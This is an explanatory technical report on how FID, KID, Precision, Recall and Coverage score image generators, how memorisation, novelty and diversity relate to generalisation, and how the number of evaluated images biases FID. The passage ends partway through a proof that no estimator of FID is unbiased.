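# Why FID, Recall and related metrics reward diversity rather than generalisation, and how sample size biases them

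## How FID, KID, Recall and Coverage score a set of generated images

An image generator is a program, now almost always a neural network, that produces images after training on existing ones. To rank generators, researchers usually take a large batch of images from each, compare the batch as a whole with a batch of real photographs, and summarise the comparison as a number. The best-known such metric is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), introduced in 2017. Related metrics include the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), Precision, Recall and Coverage. A generator's score could depend on how realistic, varied or new its images are, or on how many images researchers compare, and separating these influences requires exact definitions.

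### Generators as probability distributions

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) defines a deep generative model as a neural network that learns a probability distribution over data such as images, so that it can generate new examples resembling them. Nearly all possible arrangements of pixels in a small square picture look like television static, and a tiny fraction look like horses or trucks. A good distribution gives the horses and trucks nearly all the probability and the static almost none. Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, so researchers treat a finite collection of them as independent draws from it, and training adjusts the network until its own distribution comes close to the true one. Generating an image then means drawing one at random from the network's distribution.

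If we treat a generator as a probability distribution over images, we can test it on held-out images, meaning real photographs that played no part in training. We take the logarithm of the probability density that the model assigns to each one, then average these values to get the average log-likelihood. A higher value means that the model fits unseen photographs better.

For many models, nobody can run the test. A generative adversarial network (GAN), for example, turns a list of random numbers into a picture. It is trained to produce pictures that a second network, itself trained to tell generated pictures from real ones, will classify as real. Generating pictures with a GAN is easy, but it is hard to calculate how likely the GAN was to produce a given picture.

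Even where the likelihood is available, it can have little to do with how the pictures look. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) illustrates this with a mixture that draws from an excellent model $p$ 1% of the time and from pure noise the other 99%. The mixture's density at any image $x$ is at least $0.01\,p(x)$, so its log-likelihood is at most $\log 100$, or about 4.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), below that of $p$. The log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats even on 32 by 32 pixel images, so this loss is negligible. Conversely, a lookup table of stored training images produces convincing pictures but has a poor log-likelihood on unseen ones.

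Likelihood is also a poor guide to image quality for diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise from images and generate new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps. *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025) ranked 12,000 images from one such model by likelihood, and the highest-ranked were simple images with clean backgrounds, whatever their quality. According to Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, the loss that a diffusion model minimises in training also correlates poorly with visual quality when measured on held-out images, which is why practitioners choose FID instead.

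### From images to feature vectors

FID and its relatives need nothing from a model except pictures. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, describe the procedure that most of these scores share. With the sampling spelled out, it goes like this:

1. Draw $M$ images from the generator.
2. Take $R$ real images to compare them with.
3. Feed all of them to one pretrained network and record, for each image, a list of numbers from inside that network.
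4. Compute how far the generated lists differ, as a group, from the real ones.

The list of numbers is the image's feature vector, and $d$ is its length. The images are passed through a network because pixel distance is a poor measure of how similar two images look. Theis and colleagues cut a window out of each CIFAR-10 training image, moved the window by a pixel or more, and searched for the nearest original by pixel distance. In their examples, a shift of two pixels, which a person would hardly see, made a different image the nearest one. A network trained to recognise objects is much less sensitive to such shifts. The usual choice is Inception-v3, trained to classify ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Its last pooling layer, just before the classification step, outputs 2,048 numbers, so here $d = 2{,}048$.

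Three counts matter throughout this report. The training size $N$ is the number of images the model learned from, the evaluation size $M$ is the number of generated images scored, and the reference size $R$ is the number of real images they are compared with. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, so a generator trained on the whole training set has $N = 50{,}000$. The evaluator chooses $M$ and $R$. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), who introduced FID in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, compared 50,000 generated images with the entire training set. For CIFAR-10, this means $M = 50{,}000$ and $R = 50{,}000$, and the reference images are the ones the model trained on. In *Demystifying MMD GANs*, Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018) compared 25,000 generated images with the 10,000 test images,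 so $M = 25{,}000$, $R = 10{,}000$, and none of the reference images were in the training set.

Every score also has a population value, the one a model would get from infinitely many generated and real images. Finite samples distort it.

### FID: comparing means and covariances

Heusel and colleagues started from a general fact. Two distributions are the same when every function in a sufficiently rich family has the same average under both. Checking them all is out of the question, so they kept the averages of the features (the mean) and of their products in pairs (which give the covariance). Among all distributions with a given mean and covariance, the Gaussian or bell curve has the greatest entropy, meaning that it assumes the least beyond those two facts. They therefore treated each cloud of feature vectors as a Gaussian in $d$ dimensions and measured the gap between the two Gaussians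 by a known formula, the squared Fréchet distance:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_g - \mu_r \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(C_g + C_r - 2\,(C_g C_r)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_g$ and $\mu_r$ are the mean feature vectors of the generated and real images, and $C_g$ and $C_r$ are their covariance matrices, square tables of how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. FID is low when the generated images have, on average, the same features as the real ones and when those features vary, singly and in pairs, to the same degree. The best possible value is 0. In practice, people put the sample means and covariances into the formula as if they were exact, so the result is a plug-in estimate. With 2,048 features, each covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries to estimate.

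With a single feature the formula shrinks to something one can do by hand. The covariance matrix becomes an ordinary variance $\sigma^2$, the matrix square root becomes $\sigma_g\sigma_r$, and the second term is a perfect square:

$$\mathrm{FID} = (\mu_g - \mu_r)^2 + \sigma_g^2 + \sigma_r^2 - 2\sigma_g\sigma_r = (\mu_g - \mu_r)^2 + (\sigma_g - \sigma_r)^2$$

Suppose the real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the generated ones have mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The means contribute $1^2 = 1$ and the spread contributes $1 + 4 - 2 \cdot 1 \cdot 2 = 1$, so the FID is 2. If the generator produced the same picture every time, its standard deviation would drop to 0 and the FID would rise to $1 + 4 = 5$. A standard deviation of 3 would again give an FID of 2, because too much spread raises the FID as much as too little.

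To test the score, Heusel and colleagues damaged photographs of celebrity faces in six ways, including blurring them, adding swirls or black rectangles, and mixing in unrelated ImageNet pictures. FID rose steadily with all six kinds of damage. Their best CIFAR-10 generator had an FID of 24.8. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) lists a CIFAR-10 model with a reported FID of 1.74.

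FID is still in regular use. *Beyond Single Tokens* (2026) chooses it for CIFAR-10 as one of the better ways to measure the distance between distributions of images. It reports an FID of 3.7 for a fast generator that takes 32 steps, while the slow model that the generator was trained to imitate needed 1,024 steps to reach 7.5. Papers also report differences of well under one point as results. *Training Denoising Models of Any Architecture Without Stored Images* (2026) reports that a new method's shortfall against standard training on CIFAR-10 shrinks from 0.82 to 0.70 FID.

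FID and likelihood can rank the same models in opposite orders. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) reports CIFAR-10 results for one model, W-PCDM, trained with two weightings of its loss. One weighting gives a negative log-likelihood of 2.35 bits per dimension and an FID of 6.23, and the other gives 10.31 bits per dimension and an FID of 2.42. Lower is better on both measures, so the first version has the better likelihood and the second has the better FID. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) also found that changes in FID during training could not be predicted from the training loss.

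Two other scores are close to FID. The older Inception Score is $\exp\!\big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(p(y\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(y))\big)$, where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first distribution departs from the second. It uses no real images, and it is high when Inception-v3 confidently assigns each generated image $x$ to one class $y$ while the batch as a whole spreads over many classes. FD-DINOv2, which Stein and colleagues recommend, applies the FID formula to feature vectors from DINOv2 ViT-L/14, a network trained on 142 million images without class labels.

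### KID: comparing pairs of images

KID, which Bińkowski and colleagues introduced, works on the same Inception features but does without the Gaussians. It rests on a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy. Take some function that assigns a number to every feature vector, and compare its average over the generated images with its average over the real ones. The maximum mean discrepancy is the largest gap that any function from a fixed class can produce. A kernel, a formula for the similarity of two feature vectors, determines the class. KID uses a cubic polynomial:

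$$K(x, y) = \left(\frac{x^\top y}{d} + 1\right)^3$$

The population value of KID is the squared discrepancy, and it comes down to three average similarities, where $g$ and $g'$ are two independent generated images and $x$ and $x'$ two independent real ones:

$$\mathrm{KID} = \mathbb{E}\,K(g, g') + \mathbb{E}\,K(x, x') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,K(g, x)$$

So KID is low when a generated image and a real one are, on average, about as similar as two images from the same side. From a sample of $M$ generated and $R$ real images one estimates it as

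$$\widehat{\mathrm{KID}} = \frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} K(g_i, g_j) + \frac{1}{R(R-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} K(x_i, x_j) - \frac{2}{MR}\sum_{i,j} K(g_i, x_j)$$

The condition $i \neq j$ leaves out the comparison of each image with itself.

With $t = x^\top y / d$, KID's cubic kernel expands to $(1 + t)^3 = 1 + 3t + 3t^2 + t^3$. After averaging, the constants cancel, the term in $t$ becomes a squared difference between the mean feature vectors, the term in $t^2$ compares average products of two features, and the term in $t^3$ compares average products of three. KID therefore responds to skewness (lopsidedness) in the features as well as to their mean and variance.

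The two Gaussians from the FID example, with $d = 1$, can be used to check the formula. The averages of $x$, $x^2$ and $x^3$ are 0, 4 and 0 for the real images and 1, 2 and 4 for the generated ones. They differ by 1, 2 and 4, so the KID is $3 \cdot 1^2 + 3 \cdot 2^2 + 4^2 = 31$. KID values in practice are far smaller, partly because of the division by $d$. The best generator of bedroom pictures that Bińkowski and colleagues tested had a KID of 0.028 and an FID of 31.95.

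### Precision, Recall and Coverage: counting neighbours

FID and KID each give a single number. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) uses two, one for how realistic the generated images are and one for how much of the variety of real images they cover. Both are based on the support of a distribution, which is the set of images it can produce. Precision is meant to be the probability that a generated image lies in the support of the real distribution, and Recall is meant to be the probability that a real image lies in the support of the generator's distribution.

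Nobody can see a support directly, so they approximate it with balls. Around each feature vector in a set, draw a ball that reaches exactly to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the same set. Where images lie close together the balls are small, and where they are sparse the balls are large. The union of all the balls stands in for the support. Write $\rho_k(x_j)$ for the radius of the ball around the real image $x_j$, with its neighbours taken among the real images, and $\rho_k(g_i)$ for the radius around the generated image $g_i$, with its neighbours taken among the generated ones. Then

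$$\mathrm{Precision} = \frac{1}{M}\,\#\{\,i : \lVert g_i - x_j \rVert \le \rho_k(x_j) \text{ for some } j\,\}$$

$$\mathrm{Recall} = \frac{1}{R}\,\#\{\,j : \lVert x_j - g_i \rVert \le \rho_k(g_i) \text{ for some } i\,\}$$

where $\#$ counts the members of a set. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one ball around a real image, and Recall the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball around a generated image.

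Naeem and colleagues proposed Coverage as another way to measure variety. It keeps the balls around the real images and counts how many of them catch something:

$$\mathrm{Coverage} = \frac{1}{R}\,\#\{\,j : \lVert g_i - x_j \rVert \le \rho_k(x_j) \text{ for some } i\,\}$$

Coverage is the share of real images that have at least one generated image in their ball, the region of feature space around a real image that reaches its k-th nearest real neighbour. Precision, Recall and Coverage all range from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

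A small example shows how Recall and Coverage differ. Suppose there is one feature and $k = 1$, with real images at 0, 2, 4 and 9 and generated images at 1, 1.4 and 3.5. The balls around the real images have radii 2, 2, 2 and 5. Every generated image lies in at least one of them, so Precision is 1. The balls around 0, 2 and 4 each contain a generated image but the ball around 9 does not, so Coverage is 3/4. Recall uses balls around the generated images instead, with radii 0.4, 0.4 and 2.1. Only the last contains any real images, those at 2 and 4, so Recall is 1/2. The scores differ because the ball around the real image at 0 contains the generated images at 1 and 1.4, but neither of their balls reaches 0.

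Precision and Recall behave as their names suggest on an actual generator. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues varied the truncation of StyleGAN, a GAN that makes portraits. Truncation is a setting that confines the generator to its more typical outputs. At maximum truncation, Precision was high and Recall was zero. As they reduced truncation, Precision fell and Recall rose.

The choice of network, $k$, $M$ and $R$ differs from score to score. These are the settings in the papers that introduced or recommended each one:

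| Score | Better when | Network | Sample sizes and $k$ | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | lower | Inception-v3 | $M = 50{,}000$; $R$ = all training images | Heusel and colleagues |
| KID | lower | Inception-v3 | average of 100 estimates from subsets of 1,000 images | Bińkowski and colleagues |
| Precision, Recall | higher | VGG-16 | $M = R = 50{,}000$; $k = 3$ | Kynkäänniemi and colleagues |
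| Coverage | higher | VGG (for face images) | $M = R = 10{,}000$; $k = 5$ | Naeem and colleagues |
| FD-DINOv2 | lower | DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | $M = R = 50{,}000$ | Stein and colleagues |

VGG-16 is, like Inception-v3, an image classifier, and gives feature vectors of length 4,096.

### The memorising model

The memorising model is an imaginary generator that is especially useful for finding out what a score responds to. It produces $M$ images by drawing at random, with replacement, from the $N$ training images, so every image it produces is a copy. The lookup table of Theis and colleagues is an early version of this model.

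Its distribution has a name, the empirical distribution of the training set. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Generalization in Diffusion Distillation via Probability Flow Distance*, write it as

$$p_{\mathrm{emp}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\delta\!\left(x - y^{(i)}\right)$$

where $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(N)}$ are the training images and $\delta$ stands for a distribution with all its probability at a single point. Each training image has probability $1/N$ and every other picture has probability zero. For this model, then, $N$ is both the number of images it trained on and the number of distinct images it can ever produce.

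Real networks can come close to it. Marion and Wu point out that the training loss of a diffusion model has an exact minimum, and that a model at that minimum generates near-exact copies of its training images. This happens because the loss uses only training images with noise added, so the best possible denoiser leads back to one of them. Models in practical use evidently stop short of this minimum, since they produce new images. Zhang and colleagues describe two regimes: large models with small training sets memorise the empirical distribution, and a model of fixed size shifts to generating new samples as $N$ grows.

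Because the memorising model draws with repetition, a batch from it contains duplicates. If $N = 50{,}000$ and $M = 50{,}000$, the batch will hold about 31,600 different images on average. If $N = 1{,}000$ with the same $M$, each image will appear about fifty times. As the batch grows without limit, the mean and covariance of its feature vectors approach those of the $N$ training images, so the model's score in that limit can be calculated without a training run.

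## What generalisation, novelty and diversity mean, and how they come apart

The memorising model produces convincing photographs, but they are all copies of existing ones. Researchers who study diffusion models use more than one definition of generalisation, so whether this model generalises depends on the definition.

### Two definitions of generalisation

Marion and Wu say that a model generalises if it has both novelty and fidelity. Novelty means that its outputs are not copies of its training images. Fidelity means that the outputs look right and follow the true distribution of images. A model that outputs pure noise has perfect novelty but no fidelity. Copying the training images gives a model high fidelity without any novelty.

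Measuring novelty requires a rule for how similar two images can be before one counts as a copy of the other. In their own experiments, Marion and Wu use a network built for copy detection, and count a generated image as memorised if the cosine similarity between its feature vector and that of any training image exceeds 0.6. A different threshold would change how many images count as novel.

Zhang and colleagues define generalisation by distance instead. Write $p_\theta$ for the model's distribution, $p_{\mathrm{data}}$ for the true one and $p_{\mathrm{emp}}$ for the empirical distribution of the training set. Then a model has two errors:

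$$\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{gen}} = D(p_\theta, p_{\mathrm{data}}), \qquad \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{mem}} = D(p_\theta, p_{\mathrm{emp}})$$

$D$ measures how far apart two images are, on average, when both start from the same random noise and each is denoised according to one of the two distributions. $D$ is zero only when the distributions are identical. A smaller $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{gen}}$ means the model generalises better, but the definition sets no threshold for how small it should be. *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization* (Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz, 2020) proposes that a useful model should be closer to the true distribution than the training set is, a threshold that works with any distance. The memorising model is always exactly as far from the true distribution as the training set is, so it never meets this threshold.

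Papers use these terms differently. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) describes the Authenticity score as a measure of generalisation, but the score is only the probability that a generated image is a copy, so it covers only novelty. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, use "fidelity" for the realism of individual images and "diversity" for how much of the real distribution the generated images cover. Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Likelihood Divergence*, treat fidelity, diversity and novelty as three separate requirements. Marion and Wu use "fidelity" more broadly, so a model that produces flawless images in the wrong proportions falls short of it.

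### Copying a very large training set

As the memorising model's training set grows, every real photograph has a closer counterpart in it, and the model's distribution approaches the true one. *Statistically Optimal Generative Modeling with Maximum Deviation from the Empirical Distribution* (Vardanyan, Hunanyan and colleagues, 2023) describes how fast this happens in the Wasserstein-1 distance, the least average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. If $s$ underlying factors generate the images, the distance between a training set of $N$ images and the true distribution shrinks like $N^{-1/s}$. With $s = 10$, halving it takes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as many images. In the paper's setting, no method of learning from $N$ images has a faster rate, so copying is as good as any other method by this distance alone, up to a constant factor.

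This depends on what one assumes about the true distribution. Marion and Wu point to theoretical work in which diffusion models converge faster than the empirical distribution can, which would mean that the models do more than memorise. Marion and Wu doubt that such results explain why practical models succeed, because the proofs usually rely on limits to a network's capacity, and standard networks have enough capacity to memorise.

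It also depends on the distance used. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of images. The set of training images has probability 1 under the memorising model and, if the true distribution is continuous, probability 0 under the true distribution. The total variation distance is therefore 1, its maximum, however large $N$ is. The distance that Zhang and colleagues use compares images instead of probabilities, so it shrinks as $N$ grows.

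Their second error does not clearly distinguish a memorising model from a perfect one when $N$ is very large. The memorising model has $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{mem}} = 0$ and $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{gen}} = D(p_{\mathrm{emp}}, p_{\mathrm{data}})$. A perfect model has these values swapped. As $D(p_{\mathrm{emp}}, p_{\mathrm{data}})$ goes to zero, both errors become small for both models, although the memorising model only repeats training photographs.

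Adding a little noise to a copy does not make it a new image either. Li, Chen and Li (2024), in *A Good Score Does not Lead to A Good Generative Model*, consider a generator that picks a training image at random and adds Gaussian noise to it. With enough training images and a suitable amount of noise, its distribution is close to the true one, yet each output is recognisably a training image. A diffusion model at the exact minimum of its training loss copies in essentially this way. They prove that, given enough data, such a model still meets the accuracy condition from which standard theorems conclude that the output distribution is close to the true one, so those theorems cannot rule out copying.

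A model can also get close to the true distribution without copying its training images. Vardanyan and colleagues study GANs whose map from random numbers to images has a smooth inverse. Such a GAN approaches the true distribution at the same rate as copying does, yet it has zero probability of reproducing a training image exactly, and it is at least a distance of order $N^{-1/s}$ from every distribution made up of training images.

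A model can also be novel and realistic before it has the right distribution. In *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Shen, Hsieh and He (2026) assume that real images lie on a smooth, low-dimensional surface in the space of all pixel arrangements. They prove that if the surface is smooth enough, a diffusion model trained to only rough accuracy can cover it more finely than the training images do. The model gives each small region at least a fixed fraction of its true probability, but the proportions can still be wrong. They call this generalisation, although the model still has an error under the distance definition and falls short of full fidelity in Marion and Wu's sense.

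### Three senses of diversity

Diversity can mean the spread of the feature vectors, as measured by their covariance matrix. FID and KID both depend on this spread, but their population values don't depend on how many different images produce it. In the earlier example, the real images have one feature, $x$, with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. A generator that produces only the values −2 and 2, equally often, has the same mean and standard deviation, so its FID is 0. The averages of $x$, $x^2$ and $x^3$ are 0, 4 and 0 for both the real and generated images, so its KID is also 0. With Inception's 2,048 features, 2,049 suitably placed feature vectors are enough for a population FID of 0.

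Diversity in a second sense is the extent of the support, which Recall and Coverage respond to. They largely ignore proportions, so a region counts as covered whether a thousand generated images fall there or just a few. One of the tests that Räisä and colleagues apply to such scores uses ten clusters of real data, nine of which gradually vanish from the generated data. In one version the clusters disappear one at a time, so the support shrinks with each loss. In the other, all nine lose weight together, and the support stays complete until the weight reaches zero. In practice Recall can fall earlier, because a finite batch may contain no image from a very rare cluster. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) takes proportions into account with β-Recall, which uses only the most typical fraction β of the generated distribution and is measured for every β. Ordinary Recall is the case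 β = 1.

A generator can score well on spread but badly on support. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues measured BigGAN, a GAN, on single ImageNet classes. For lemons and broccoli, FID was quite good, but Recall was very low, so the generator missed much of the variation. Pictures of lemons vary little to begin with, so a generator that misses much of that variation loses little spread.

Gulrajani and colleagues use "diversity" in a third sense, to mean any difference between a distribution and a finite sample from it. They show why this is hard to measure. Suppose that $m$ generated images are enough to estimate some score to within $\epsilon$, and replace the model with one that copies a fixed stock of $m^2$ of its images. A batch of $m$ images from the stock contains about 0.5 duplicate pairs on average, so it will often look like a batch from the original model. The two population values must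 then differ by less than $2\epsilon$. If 1,000 images are enough to estimate the score, a stock of a million will score almost the same as the full distribution. None of the four scores is designed to measure diversity in this sense. FID and KID respond to it only to the extent that a finite stock's feature averages differ from its source's, and Recall and Coverage only to the extent that a small stock leaves gaps or repeats in the batch.

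### Five imagined generators

The table applies these notions to five generators. The last one adds slight noise to 50,000 training images. "Close to the truth" means close under a distance that compares images, such as Wasserstein-1.

| Generator | Novel | Faithful | Diverse | Generalises: novel and faithful | Generalises: close to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | yes | no | yes, but unlike real images | no | no |
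| Copies of 64 images | no | realistic, wrong distribution | very little | no | no |
| Copies of 50,000 images | no | largely | in spread and coverage, but only a finite stock | no | roughly, and better as the stock grows |
| New images of half the classes | yes | realistic, wrong distribution | within those classes | no | no |
| Training images with slight noise | only if near-copies count as new | largely | much like 50,000 copies | no, if near-copies count as copies | roughly, as for 50,000 copies |

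If a generator produces pure noise, with every pixel equally likely to take any value, its support contains every possible image, including every photograph of a horse. In practice, it will never produce such a photograph. Recall would still count this generator as covering every real image if it used the true support. It avoids this only because it estimates the support from a finite batch.

The total variance of the 64 copied images, summed over all features, is on average 63/64 of the true value. But that variance lies in at most 63 of the 2,048 possible directions, so the covariance matrix is badly wrong. With 50,000 images, the variance can extend in all 2,048 directions. The support is still only 50,000 points, but they are dense enough that most of the real distribution counts as covered under the Coverage metric.

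Under the distance definition, a large enough copier generalises better than a generator that makes new images of only half the classes. The copier's error goes to zero as it stores more images. If the classes are equally common, the generator puts half of its probability in the wrong place, and this error remains however many images it trained on. Yet the generator makes new, realistic images, which no copier can do, and it would pass if fidelity meant only realism.

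The better ranking depends on the use. Jiralerspong and colleagues give precision medicine as a field where leaking training data is unacceptable, so the copier is useless there. Vardanyan and colleagues mention enlarging datasets that are expensive to collect, and copies don't help with that either. Gulrajani and colleagues accept that memorising the training set could be a valid solution for some tasks, such as learning to recover an object's pose.

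### Why distance from the training images is not enough

One test for generalisation measures the average distance from each generated image to its nearest training image. An average near zero reveals copying. Zhang and colleagues object that a large average proves little about generalisation, because pure noise is also far from the training images.

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, scaled here to run from 0 to 1. An image of uniform random noise has an average squared distance of at least $3{,}072/12 = 256$ from any training image, or a distance of about 16 or more. Adding noise with standard deviation 0.01 to a training image moves it by only about $0.01\sqrt{3{,}072} \approx 0.55$. The test correctly places this near-copy close to the training set, but the random noise gets the best result. A generator that produced one new image repeatedly, or that left out half the classes,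 would also pass.

Beyond a certain point, a greater distance between generated images and the training set is evidence against generalisation. A generator that matched the true distribution would produce images about as far from the training set as held-out photographs are. Let $a$ be the average distance from a generated image to its nearest training image, which equals the smallest Wasserstein-1 distance between the generator's distribution and any distribution over the training images. Let $b$ be the Wasserstein-1 distance between the training set and the true distribution. By the triangle inequality, the generator's distribution is at least $a - b$ from the true one.

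Models that neither copy nor generalise also arise in theory. Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*, analyse simplified diffusion models for which $N$ is comparable to the number of pixels. They distinguish between overfitting the training objective, memorising the training images and failing to match the true distribution. After long training, their model fits its objective almost perfectly through narrow adjustments around each training image. Away from those images, it acts as if the data were pure noise and no longer captures even their covariance. It need not reproduce any training image, so a test for copies could miss the failure.

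A model can also reconstruct noisy training images better than noisy validation images, whether or not any particular image it generates is a copy. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) reports that this gap grows in leading diffusion models as training continues.

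## How the number of images evaluated biases FID

If a generator's distribution exactly matched that of real photographs, its population FID would be 0. Its measured FID would still be above 0, because an evaluator has to estimate the mean and covariance of the generator's feature vectors from only $M$ images. This bias depends on $M$, on the dimension of the feature vectors and on the generator, so it can change which of two models scores better.

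### Why a perfect generator scores above zero

Suppose the features of real images follow a Gaussian distribution in which every feature has variance 1 and no two features are correlated, so the covariance matrix is the identity matrix $I$. Suppose also that the evaluator knows this distribution exactly. The features of a perfect generator's images follow the same distribution, but the evaluator sees only $M$ of those images.

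The sample mean of each feature differs from the true mean by a random error with variance $1/M$. This error is zero on average, but FID squares it, so positive and negative errors don't cancel. Over $d$ features, the squared errors add up to $d/M$ on average.

The covariance term works similarly. Write the sample covariance matrix as $I + H$, where $H$ contains the errors. When the errors are small, $(I+H)^{1/2} \approx I + H/2 - H^2/8$, so

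$$\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(I + (I+H) - 2(I+H)^{1/2}\right) \approx \tfrac{1}{4}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H^2)$$

The errors themselves cancel, which leaves a quarter of the sum of their squares. For Gaussian features, the average squared error is about $2/M$ for each of the $d$ variances on the diagonal and $1/M$ for each of the $d(d-1)$ entries off it. Together they come to $d(d+1)/M$. With the contribution of the means, the average FID of a perfect generator is, to leading order,

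$$\frac{d}{M} + \frac{d(d+1)}{4M} = \frac{d(d+5)}{4M}$$

For a single feature this is $1.5/M$, which closely matches an exact result. Bińkowski and colleagues derived the expected FID for one-dimensional Gaussians. With a perfect generator, variance 1 and a known reference, it is $2 + 1/M - 2c_M$, where $c_M$ is the average sample standard deviation. This average is about $1 - 1/(4M)$, slightly below the true value of 1, so the expected FID is again about $1.5/M$. With only ten images, the exact value is 0.155 and the approximation gives 0.15.

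With Inception's 2,048 features and $M = 50{,}000$, the leading term is 21.0. The means contribute only 0.04, and the covariance matrix contributes the rest. A typical entry of that matrix is off by just 0.0045, but there are about 4.2 million entries, and every squared error raises the FID. The bias is proportional to the variance of the features, so it is smaller for real photographs, whose Inception features vary much less than those in this example.

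A finite set of real images adds a bias of its own. If the evaluator also estimates the reference mean and covariance, from $R$ independent real images, the leading term becomes

$$\frac{d(d+5)}{4}\left(\frac{1}{M} + \frac{1}{R}\right)$$

Generating more images can't make up for a small reference set. When Bińkowski and colleagues compared 25,000 generated images with the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, about 70% of the bias in a perfect generator's FID would have come from the reference set.

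### Why the bias depends on the generator

Real features have unequal variances, and real generators are imperfect. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, derive an expansion that covers both complications when the features are Gaussian and the reference is known. Its leading term is

$$\frac{1}{M}\left[\mathrm{Tr}(C_g) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i + \sum_{i<j}\frac{\lambda_i\lambda_j}{\lambda_i+\lambda_j}\right]$$

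Here $C_g$ is the covariance matrix of the generated images, $C_r$ is that of the real images, and the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $(C_g^{1/2} C_r C_g^{1/2})^{1/2}$. If the generated and real features vary along the same directions, $\lambda_i$ is the standard deviation of the generated images along direction $i$ multiplied by that of the real images. Setting every $\lambda_i$ to 1 gives $d(d+5)/(4M)$ again.

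All three parts of the expression grow with the spread of the generated images, so a more varied generator has a larger bias. In the earlier one-feature example, the real images had mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and a generator with mean 1 had an FID of 2 whether its standard deviation was 1 or 3. The bias is $(1 + 1)/M = 2/M$ for a standard deviation of 1 and $(9 + 3)/M = 12/M$ for a standard deviation of 3. With 100 images, the expected scores are about 2.02 and 2.12, so the less varied generator looks better although the two are equally far from the real distribution. A generator that produced the same picture every time would have a poor FID, but one image would be enough to measure it because its own images would add no bias.

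Bińkowski and colleagues give an example in which the bias makes an imperfect generator look better than a perfect one. The real distribution is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One generator matches it exactly, and the other is slightly too narrow, with standard deviation $1 - 1/M$, where $M$ is the number of samples evaluated. The true FID is 0 for the perfect generator and $1/M^2$ for the narrow one. But the narrow generator's expected measured FID is lower for every $M$ of 2 or more, because its bias is smaller by more than $1/M^2$. With $M = 10$, the true values are 0.01 for the narrow generator and 0 for the perfect one, while the expected measurements are 0.140 and 0.155.

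The error in that example is tiny, and the narrow generator changes with $M$, so Bińkowski and colleagues also built a case closer to practice. It has 2,048 features. Inception's features are never negative, and about 2% of them are typically exactly zero, so they drew vectors from Gaussians and replaced every negative number with zero. They compared two artificial generators with a known reference distribution:

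| | Variance of a typical feature | True FID | Measured, $M = 50{,}000$ | Measured, $M = 100{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less varied generator | 0.34 | 1123.0 | 1133.7 | 1128.0 |
| More varied generator | 1.9 | 1114.8 | 1136.2 | 1126.4 |

The more varied generator is better by 8.2 points. With 50,000 images, however, its bias was 21.4 points and the other generator's was 10.7, so it scored worse in all 100 trials. With 100,000 images, both biases roughly halved, and the more varied generator scored better in every trial. These features aren't Gaussian, but the formula above still works well for the less varied generator, predicting a bias of 10.6.

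Repeating the evaluation would have given nearly the same wrong answer, since the standard deviations at 50,000 images were only 0.2 and 0.5. An FID estimate can be far too high yet hardly change from one batch to the next because the random errors in millions of covariance entries have a nearly constant sum of squares.

### FID between real photographs

The same effect appears without any generator. Bińkowski and colleagues measured the FID between CIFAR-10's training images and its test images, which come from the same source. With samples of 10,000 images, the FID was about 8.1 and still falling as the samples grew. They drew the samples with replacement, but report similar results without it.

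This value is far higher than the 1.74 that Stein and colleagues list for a CIFAR-10 generator, but this doesn't show that the generator's pictures are more realistic than photographs. Published FIDs usually come from 50,000 generated images and the full training set, so the two numbers have different biases. They were also computed with different reference images, and the generator was trained on the images in its own reference set.

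The same paper's results tables list an FID for real test images of 6.11 for CIFAR-10, 2.49 for bedrooms and 2.25 for celebrity faces, instead of 0. CIFAR-10 has the smallest reference set, with 10,000 images against 25,000 for the others, which would account for part of the difference.

Bińkowski and colleagues conclude that FIDs are comparable only when computed from the same number of images. Their example with 2,048 features shows that the comparison can be wrong even then.

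### Why no estimator of FID is free of bias

Bińkowski and colleagues prove that no formula using a fixed number of images gives the right FID on average for every generator. Suppose that such a formula existed and used $M$ images. Now suppose we mix two Gaussian generators, A and B, so that each image comes from A with probability $\alpha$ and from B otherwise. Averaging the formula over all combinations of sources for the $M$ images gives a polynomial in $\alpha$ of degree at most $M$.

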